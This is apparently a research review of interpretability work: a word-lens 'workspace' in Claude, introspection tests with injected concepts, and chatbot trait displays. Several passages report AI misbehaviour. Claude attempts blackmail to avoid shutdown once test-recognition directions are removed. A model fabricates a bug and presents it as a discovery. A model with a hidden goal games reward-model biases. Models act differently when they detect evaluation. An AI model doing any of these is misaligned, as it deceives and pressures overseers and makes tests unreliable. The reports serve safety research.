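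Some results concern reasoning that never appears in the text. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must first identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and when the researchers swapped its direction for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps worked in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so swapping in "ant" probably didn't work just by adding "6" directly.

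Claude used the same information in other tasks without needing these directions. The researchers gave Claude Spanish passages and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
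| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Check for a change of language (a French sentence is present) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, but in the last two it had no effect on the model's output, like the grid that Lepori and colleagues studied. The lens directions account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero in the strongest version of the test.

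The lens finds directions that lead to words, so these directions can be expected to affect what Claude reports. Their role in silent reasoning is less predictable, and a training experiment on Haiku 4.5 adds evidence for it. The researchers trained the model only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. In tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports about software bugs it had invented fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second set of tests, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

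### Fiction, role-play and the Assistant's reactions

The lens also shows that post-training changes the point of view. In the Tylenol example, after the words "all my pain", the pre-trained model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels", whatever the dose. For the overdose, the post-trained model's readout was "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". This readout contained the Assistant's reaction while the model was still reading the user's message. A display that treated every readout on the user's words as part of the user model would therefore attribute the Assistant's reaction to the user.

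Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that the system model might include a feature for fiction or fact, and the lens shows something close to it. When the post-trained model played one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high just before its reply. They didn't when the model's instructions identified it as Claude, or when the pre-trained network read the same transcripts. "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the transcripts, so the model wasn't repeating it from there. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents its reply as a departure from what it would normally write. This is some of the best evidence here for the narrow sense, although there was no control in which a user pasted in someone else's story.

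The researchers also forced Claude to begin its answer by choosing the option it had previously rejected, such as cheap food over animal welfare or the reverse. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, much more than when they forced Claude to state a wrong fact or to attribute a senseless preference to someone else. Claude rarely wrote the objection in its answer, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose. This signal does distinguish the system's own preferences from other people's, as the narrow sense requires.

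Their most striking example is harder to interpret. They told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden idea nearly always appeared in the lens, and "damn" appeared with it in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the pre-trained network. When they told the model to think about the bridge, "damn" never appeared. The word looks like a reaction to the model's failure to suppress the idea, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction alone may have caused it. They could test this by comparing trials in which the model suppresses the idea with trials in which it fails.

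### Recognition of tests and unspoken plans

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test gives false reassurance. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's e-mail and discovers that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut Claude down the same day. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens suggesting that the situation was not real, including "scenario", "mock" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

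| | Normal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning mentions a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test therefore contributed to Claude's good behaviour but didn't fully explain it, since Claude still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. Most of the 28 tokens describe the situation as unreal, without implying that anyone is testing Claude. So the experiment shows a representation of the situation that affects Claude's behaviour, which is a system model only in the loose sense. Displaying these tokens could also mislead users, because "fictional" appears both when Claude plays a character and when it suspects a trick.

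Marks and colleagues describe a case that comes closer to the narrow sense, in which a description of a particular system, combined with the system's recognition of a test, changed what it did. Researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

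The lens has also revealed content that is missing from a model's output. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model made that decision and "fake" as it began to write about adding the bug. The researchers picked cases like this one, but they also ran a more systematic test on a model whose hidden goal was to please the automated judges used in training by exploiting their biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The two words never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens did not detect them in the model that had it.

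Words such as "AI", "assistant" and "bot" also appeared at this point. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a self-model in a rather literal sense". But the input contains the label "Assistant" just before each reply, so these words may partly reflect that label.

### What the outside reviewers thought

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the study, including Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind. Nanda replicated the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he finds the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling but is not convinced by every detail about its structure. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step. A simpler explanation is therefore possible in those cases, such as a general "Frenchness" that contributes to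 both "France" and "Paris".

Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses for people who audit models. Unlike an ordinary user who saw "panic" on a display, an auditor could run further experiments to check it.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they also list differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the first draft of the study had not shown this for Claude. Anthropic then added an experiment with blends of two country names, in which early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through the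 network settled on one country. Another concern was capacity, since the lens finds about 25 active directions at a time and human working memory holds three or four items. Many of the directions turned out to correspond to related words, and when a list contained unrelated words, only about six were present at once.

Another difference is that activity in the brain can sustain itself through loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the internals of language models. They remain very uncertain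 whether such models have experiences, and somewhat uncertain whether the results show a global workspace at all.

The workspace isn't a self-representation, since the pre-trained network already has a workspace that shows no sign of the Assistant's point of view. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years.

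## Whether models can report their own internal states

If a chatbot could accurately describe its internal states, a display could show its answers to questions about them. This would require no probes or decoders and would work on closed models. A chatbot's answers about the user's traits and its own confidence are often wrong or missing, but this may be partly because it was trained to decline such questions. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can report internal states that the researchers set themselves.

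### What counts as introspection

A report is introspective only if it is accurate, the state it describes caused it, and an outsider could not infer it from the same text. A report can be accurate even if the state it describes did not cause it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer but may have learned to say so in training, without examining itself.

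Philosophers call the third condition privileged access. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your face or behaviour. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, describe a case in which a model seemed to have such access. After writing a sentence, it correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Song and colleagues then asked for a "crazy" sentence, and the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, while for a "factual" sentence it reported a low one. A different model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

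Ordinary conversation can't show whether a model is introspecting or making up its answer, because nobody in the conversation knows what the model's internal state was. The training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can write a convincing description of its own state without using its activations as evidence. A proper test needs an internal state that the researcher knows independently of the model's report and can change while the input text stays the same.

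Lindsey's fourth condition for introspection is that the report must come from an internal representation of having the thought, which Lindsey calls metacognitive. If someone stimulates neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become the most probable, which would not count as introspection. The experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

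### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment plants a concept in Claude's activations and asks whether Claude detects it. To make a vector for "bread", one records the activations just before Claude replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request about other words:

v = h(bread) − mean of h(other words).

The researcher then tells Claude that they can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The researcher adds the vector at one layer from just before this question until the end of Claude's reply. The prompt is the same with and without the injection.

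A second model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected concept, and then name the right one. Without the ordering rule, Claude could have inferred the concept from what it had already written. In one failed trial, Claude denied any injection, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

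Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Claude usually didn't report weak injections, while strong ones made it talk about the concept and lose track of the question. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" probably doesn't explain the results.

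Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts to test two of the largest open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, in more detail.

| Model | Claims a detection | Claims a detection and names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
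| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the injection strengths differ. The Qwen and Llama rows also use the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent replies.

The last two rows suggest that models detect more than they report. Developers train chatbots to deny having thoughts or feelings, and removing the direction for refusal seems to remove some of this denial. But chatbot training also makes the reports meaningful. The pre-trained version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, the ability to report injections first appeared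 after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Detecting that something is wrong but not what

In most cases where the open models claimed to detect an injected concept, they failed to identify it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it.

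Lederman and Mahowald also changed the model's acknowledgement of the instructions from "Ok" to the name of the concept, such as "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was smaller, from 23% to 34%. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly by one mechanism and guess its content by another. When a model names the concept correctly, the injection may simply have made that word more probable.

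Their control questions also show how unreliable the claims of detection are. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it agreed to any of these control claims, so it does detect some injections, but the raw rate of 54% overstates how often.

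### Detection that disappears before the output

A model's activations can also show a detection that its answer doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed them before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through traces left in its stored activations. The text of the first exchange was fixed, so the model couldn't find clues in its own words.

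When researchers asked a 64-layer model whether there had been an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one, so by the usual standard the model can't introspect. But when they applied the logit lens to earlier layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9%, with false alarms at 0.8%. The model also often picked the injected concept from a list of nine. In the best condition, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification. It correctly identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

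These results don't show that models have a hidden but reliable ability to detect injections. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Telling Qwen, falsely, that someone had changed its weights worked at least as well as telling it the truth. Injections also shifted its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The last layers may therefore be suppressing some unjustified "yes" answers along with correct ones.

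### Words placed in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested states closer to ordinary use. In one experiment, Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the researcher filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. When the researcher had injected the vector for "bread" while Claude read the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no such effect.

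Claude's reply evidently depends on what its activations represented before the word appeared, not just on how well the word fits the text. This is some of the best evidence that a model uses its earlier internal states without being asked to introspect. But when Claude accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it, and the wording of its reply did not distinguish the made-up reason from the part that depended on its internal state.

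### Control of internal states on request

Lindsey also asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In all the models, the activations moved towards the vector for "aquariums", and they moved less when the models were told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the concept faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the words. The workspace study found a similar pattern with forbidden ideas.

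Here, though, the prompt names the concept, and attention could carry it forward without any monitoring of internal states. Aoki and colleagues removed that clue by asking models to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and maximise a score they received after each attempt, without telling them what it measured. The score came from a probe on the activations, for example for positive sentiment. If a model could sense and adjust its own state, rewarding positive and negative sentiment should have pushed the probe's output in opposite directions. But on the sentiment data, the output drifted upwards under both rewards and under random scores. Across four models and three datasets, the effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent.

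This test is demanding, because a model could have access to its state and still fail to learn how to use it from 50 numbers. But the test does show that results from the instruction "think about aquariums" are weak evidence of control over states that the text doesn't name.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might know what it is about to do even if it can't describe its activations. In *Introspect-Bench*, a set of tests from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, models must answer without writing out any reasoning. The four tasks are:

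- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own answer
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning
- identify which of five versions of a question led to one of its replies
- recover a secret word from clues that it wrote itself

On average, models predicted their own choices better than other models did (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were also closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own policy, meaning their tendency to respond in particular ways.

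A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour may have a simpler source than a representation of its own states. The model can use itself as a stand-in, and no other model resembles it as closely. It can also begin to compute its answer and read the required property from the result, which gives it information that another model lacks. Earlier results were also mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same record, whereas Song and colleagues found no such advantage for judgments of grammar.

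Training can produce self-reports that are harder to dismiss. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five product attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included only choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the weights. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the correlation between its reports and its choices rose to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

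The weights were random, so the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and it couldn't see its earlier choices. However, training may have stored a fact about each character that the model looks up for both tasks. In that case, the model isn't observing a decision as it happens.

### Tests that an outsider can pass

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of evidence that models can report their internal states. In the first, researchers label texts according to some measurement of a model's activations, show the model labelled examples, and ask it to label new texts. If the labels depend on something visible in the text, anyone could learn them without access to the activations, so success would not by itself show that the model knows its own activations.

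One such experiment gave a model a false statement, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and asked it to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome". These vectors are taken before the first layer, so they contain nothing the network has computed.

| Model and belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier given two words |
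|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

In another experiment of this kind, the labels came from a probe for whether an action was ethical. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, its direction no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer. Garg's argument about floors therefore applies to self-reports too. The results show that the original successes didn't need privileged access, but they don't rule out that the models have it.

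Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, since the injection doesn't change the text. But a model may detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. That alone proves little, because the only other option was to report that nothing had happened. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama still mostly chose an injected thought, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

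A model could have passed this version just by reading the prompt, so the failure may reflect poor use of the answer options as much as poor introspection. Either way, when these models report "an injected thought", the report doesn't identify where the disturbance came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar confusion in image-processing models, which often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture. Claude did better in one of Lindsey's tests. When a concept was injected over a sentence, it could often both name the concept as its "thought" and copy the sentence correctly. But the prompt told Claude which of the two to report, and a display would need the model to work that out itself.

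### Whether detecting an anomaly is enough

The two sides agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether a model that detects a disturbance in its own activations is introspecting.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's report of an injected disturbance as introspection if the disturbance causes the report internally and the report isn't a direct translation of it. The test avoids both free-form answers and a bias towards "yes". The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three open models chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, which raised these rates, but random vectors of the same size didn't work.

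The researchers also found that one group of attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, affects whether the model reports anything. One or two heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the two groups were given activations from injections at different positions, the model usually named the position that matched the later heads' activations.

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires more than an accurate report with an internal cause. It also requires a second-order representation, which is a representation of another representation. They compare this to a program that can inspect its own variables as well as use them. Suppose an injection makes an activation vector longer, and a long vector directly raises the probability of "my activations were altered". The report would be accurate and internally caused, but the mechanism would be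 no more introspective than a thermostat. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an influential theory describes human introspection as something like the weaker kind, in which people receive a real signal that something is off but invent an account of what it is.

The rate of correct reports cannot show whether a model detects an injection itself or only a cue such as the length of the activation vector, because either mechanism can produce the same answers. An experiment would have to separate the injection from the cue. Following suggestions by Singh and colleagues, researchers could compare injections that leave the vector's length unchanged with ordinary inputs that make it unusually long. If the model reports an injection whenever the vector is unusually long, it is detecting length. If it reports only the actual injections, researchers could repeat the test with other cues and other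 kinds of disturbance, then check whether the same signal makes the model hedge or correct itself in ordinary tasks. Removing the signal should then impair hedging and self-correction without affecting performance on the original task.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a vector and adding its opposite can both trigger detection, which a single "yes" direction couldn't explain. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds a partial overlap between the components involved in reporting injected anomalies and those involved in reporting signals that arise naturally in the network. But nobody has yet shown that the detection signal helps a chatbot monitor its ordinary work.

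A designer doesn't need to resolve the philosophical dispute. A thermostat is useful if it is reliable, and a chatbot's reports would be too.

### Why a display should compare reports with readouts

A model's "yes" and "no" answers can differ in reliability. Suppose half of a set of conversations contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of them without false alarms. A "yes" is then certain to be right, but after a "no" the chance of an injection is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. Seeing no false alarms in 100 injection-free trials doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, if only one conversation in 1,000 contains an anomaly and the model still detects 20% of them, about 2% of its "yes" answers would be right.

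A model's denial that it is in some state is particularly weak evidence when the state resembles a feeling. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected directions for pain into models. The injected state changed their behaviour, and a classifier could read it at the point where the model formed its answer. But questions about the state produced no more reports of it than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the same models could name the state without error.

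Developers could therefore train models to report facts that researchers can check. Geiping (2026) does this in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, whose title refers to the human sense of where one's limbs are. Many large models send each token to a few of several hundred specialised subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess would be right once in 256 attempts. The models learned this and similar tasks without losing other abilities. A display with access to the activations could look up the expert directly, so the practical hope is that such training also improves reports about states that are harder to measure. This has not yet been shown.

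Access to activations can also help researchers judge a report without knowing the right answer. In the experiment with fictional characters, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing a product and to reporting a preference. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models whose reports matched their choices, compared with 0.08 in models whose reports didn't. A low similarity would suggest that a fluent explanation has little to do with the decision it describes, but so far the method has been shown to work only on this one trained task.

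Self-reports and readouts tend to fail for different reasons. Training to deny internal states can suppress a report, and a change of wording can reverse it. A probe avoids both problems, but it may be mislabelled or read something the model doesn't use. When a report and a readout disagree, as they did in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, a researcher can use the disagreement to decide what to investigate. Agreement is less informative, because both may simply reflect the text. The stronger check is to change the activations while keeping the text fixed and see whether the readout, the report and the model's behaviour change together.

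## Displays that have been built and how people used them

In 2024, Chen and colleagues turned their probes into a working display called TalkTuner. It shows only the user model, which is half of what Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed. A group at the MIT Media Lab has since built two displays of the system's traits, and several public tools let people browse a network's internal features. Commercial chatbots have similar-looking pages that list what the product has saved about a user, but these show stored text rather than activations.

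### TalkTuner

TalkTuner adds a panel to a chat with Llama-2-Chat-13B. The panel lists the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, all marked "unknown" at the start. As the conversation goes on, the reading probes supply a value and a percentage for each trait. Users can open a trait to see the percentages for its sub-categories, which for age are child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

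The user can also pin a value, such as "female". The control probes then push the chatbot's activations towards that value while it writes. The user can regenerate the last answer, and an "Answer Changed" alert appears if it changes. Someone who suspects that the chatbot gives women different advice can check this in a few clicks, without typing a false statement about themselves.

The readings can move on very little evidence. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an account of the project for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, mentions that even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age reading from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult". The model may have a default assumption about people who write this greeting, or the probe may be unreliable on such short text, and the panel can't show which. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science who wrote about the display for *The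 Atlantic*, says in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* that it is weird to see the dials turn during a conversation.

### What 19 people made of it

Chen and colleagues tried TalkTuner on 19 people, most of whom had backgrounds in science and technology. The participants did three tasks and used three versions of the interface: a plain chat, a chat with the panel, and a chat with the panel and its controls.

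After six turns, the readouts were right about the participants 78% of the time. This accuracy may partly reflect how similar the participants were. Weaver describes them as students, and a panel that always showed "adult" and "college" would be right about those two traits for nearly any group of university students. Over all turns, the readouts were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With only 19 people, a few unusual conversations could produce a gap of this size, but Zaman and Garimella later found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, where Llama 3.3 70B missed half of the women.

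A readout that was wrong about the user could still match the chatbot's behaviour. A woman who saw "male" on the panel when the chatbot recommended a suit would know why she got that advice and could use the controls to correct the assumption.

The participants liked both parts of the display. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.11 for wanting to see the user model and 6.00 for wanting to use the controls. According to the project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, eleven of them enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future. Seven said it made the chatbot more transparent.

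Some participants also found biases that nobody had pointed out to them. In one case, the chatbot shortened a trip to the Maldives when the participant's socioeconomic status was set to low. A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot that picks words with some randomness can write two different itineraries with the same settings. But the researchers' tests had already shown that the control probes change answers in the expected direction. According to the project page, such discoveries often undermined participants' trust in the chatbot. That may be good if the trust was unjustified.

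Some participants were uncomfortable with the panel and felt that the chatbot was watching them. One said that a person with a low income might not like having to set that trait to "low" by hand. Others worried about who else could see the readings. Weaver quotes Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot that learns during a friendly conversation how much the buyer is ready to spend. Even so, one participant preferred seeing and adjusting a user model to having an invisible one.

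The study is good evidence that technically minded people find such a panel interesting and can use it to explore a chatbot's behaviour. It didn't measure whether they got better advice or relied on the chatbot more sensibly. The ratings also came from people trying the tool for the first time, and the novelty could wear off.

### Neural Transparency

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display for people who design their own chatbots. A designer writes a system prompt, such as instructions to be warm and supportive, and the display predicts the chatbot's character before the first message. It covers eight pairs of opposite traits, including empathetic versus unempathetic, sycophantic versus honest, and hallucinatory versus truthful.

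The predictions come from persona vectors. For each pair of traits, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote 40 questions and five pairs of opposing system prompts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers. GPT-4.1-mini rated them so that the researchers could drop the ones that didn't express the intended trait. If b is the persona vector computed from the two sets of remaining answers, and a is the activation vector at the last token of the designer's system prompt, the score is

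s = (a · b) / ‖b‖.

The researchers then divided each score by the most extreme score they got from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. For example, if a prompt scores 1.2 for empathy and the most extreme prompt scores 4, the display shows "empathetic, 30%". The percentages in TalkTuner, by contrast, are probabilities estimated by a probe.

The display is a sunburst, a ring of wedges that extend further out for stronger traits. Green marks desirable traits, red harmful ones, and grey neutral ones such as formality.

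To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write system prompts that express each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight pairs, including empathy and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. These prompts describe the character in words, so a text-only classifier might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one. They also used the same prompts to choose the layer, which would make the fit look somewhat better than it is.

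They also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. A designer who only shortened a prompt could see the wedges grow and conclude that the chatbot's character had changed.

### What the sunburst changed

In the experiment, 80 people in the United States each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise the prompt. Of these, 42 saw the sunburst, and the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. The table gives the averages for the two groups.

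| | Without sunburst | With sunburst |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Different prompts tried | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Reached the desired character (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.042). The finished chatbots had similar scores in both groups, so the sunburst doesn't seem to have changed what people built. It didn't affect their confidence in predicting unintended behaviour either. Yet those who saw it rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05.

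The result for trust is fragile. The two groups differed significantly in how much trust they had at the end of the study, but not in how much their trust changed during it. The researchers also made ten comparisons of this kind between the groups' questionnaire answers. Even if no real differences existed, ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

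If the increase in trust is real, it isn't clearly an improvement, because people didn't feel better able to predict the chatbot. One participant who had asked for honesty saw on the display that honesty had little weight, and then the chatbot made a false statement. A useful display should lower trust in a case like this, as TalkTuner did for some participants who found biases.

Before anyone saw a sunburst, all 80 participants guessed how strongly their prompt would produce each trait. Their guesses differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. (The sixteenth, "toxic", was never active.) They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

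However, the study compared people's guesses with the scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour. The scores use a scale that runs up to the most extreme prompt Haiku could write. Someone who rates empathy 8 out of 10 isn't using that scale, so there is no particular reason for the two numbers to agree. The guesses did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits, at 0.68 for empathy, so people could tell roughly which prompts would score higher even if their numbers were off. The researchers acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have exaggerated the errors. Everyone guessed before the display appeared, so these results can't show whether it would have improved the guesses.

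### A display that follows the conversation

A system prompt sets a chatbot's initial character, which can change as people talk to it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a sunburst that updates after every message. It uses a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only six pairs of traits, to avoid overwhelming people. The reading comes from the last token of the user's message, so the display can change before the reply appears. A second panel plots one trait over the conversation. Under the user's message, a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" names the trait that has just changed most.

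The study had 246 participants, who each chatted with two chatbots for ten minutes. One was a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people still had none, 85 had a static sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 had the live version. After each chat, they rated the chatbot on all six pairs of traits. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and computed

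error = √[(1/6) Σ (rating − score)²],

where the sum runs over the six pairs and the score is the average over the conversation. If a participant rates empathy at 1 when the score is −0.38, and gets the other five exactly right, the error is 1.38 / √6, or about 0.56.

In the first session, the errors were around 0.6 to 0.7, and talking to the chatbot didn't reduce them. For the assistant, ratings made after the chat had an average error of 0.63 against the starting scores, compared with 0.57 for guesses made from the system prompt alone. In the second session, people with either display had lower errors than people without one (d = −0.36), and errors were lower with the live display than with the static one (d = −0.32). The d value is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people. A d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a display would have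 a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The displays helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores were harder to predict.

Unlike people with a display, those without one became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although their ratings hadn't become more accurate.

This is the largest study of such a display, and it has a proper comparison group. But it measures participants' accuracy against the display's own scores, which one group saw throughout the conversation and another never saw. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't simply copy a number. That is true, but someone who remembers that the empathy wedge was usually short still has an advantage that has little to do with understanding the model. The study does clearly show that people can follow a live display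 and combine its readings over ten minutes.

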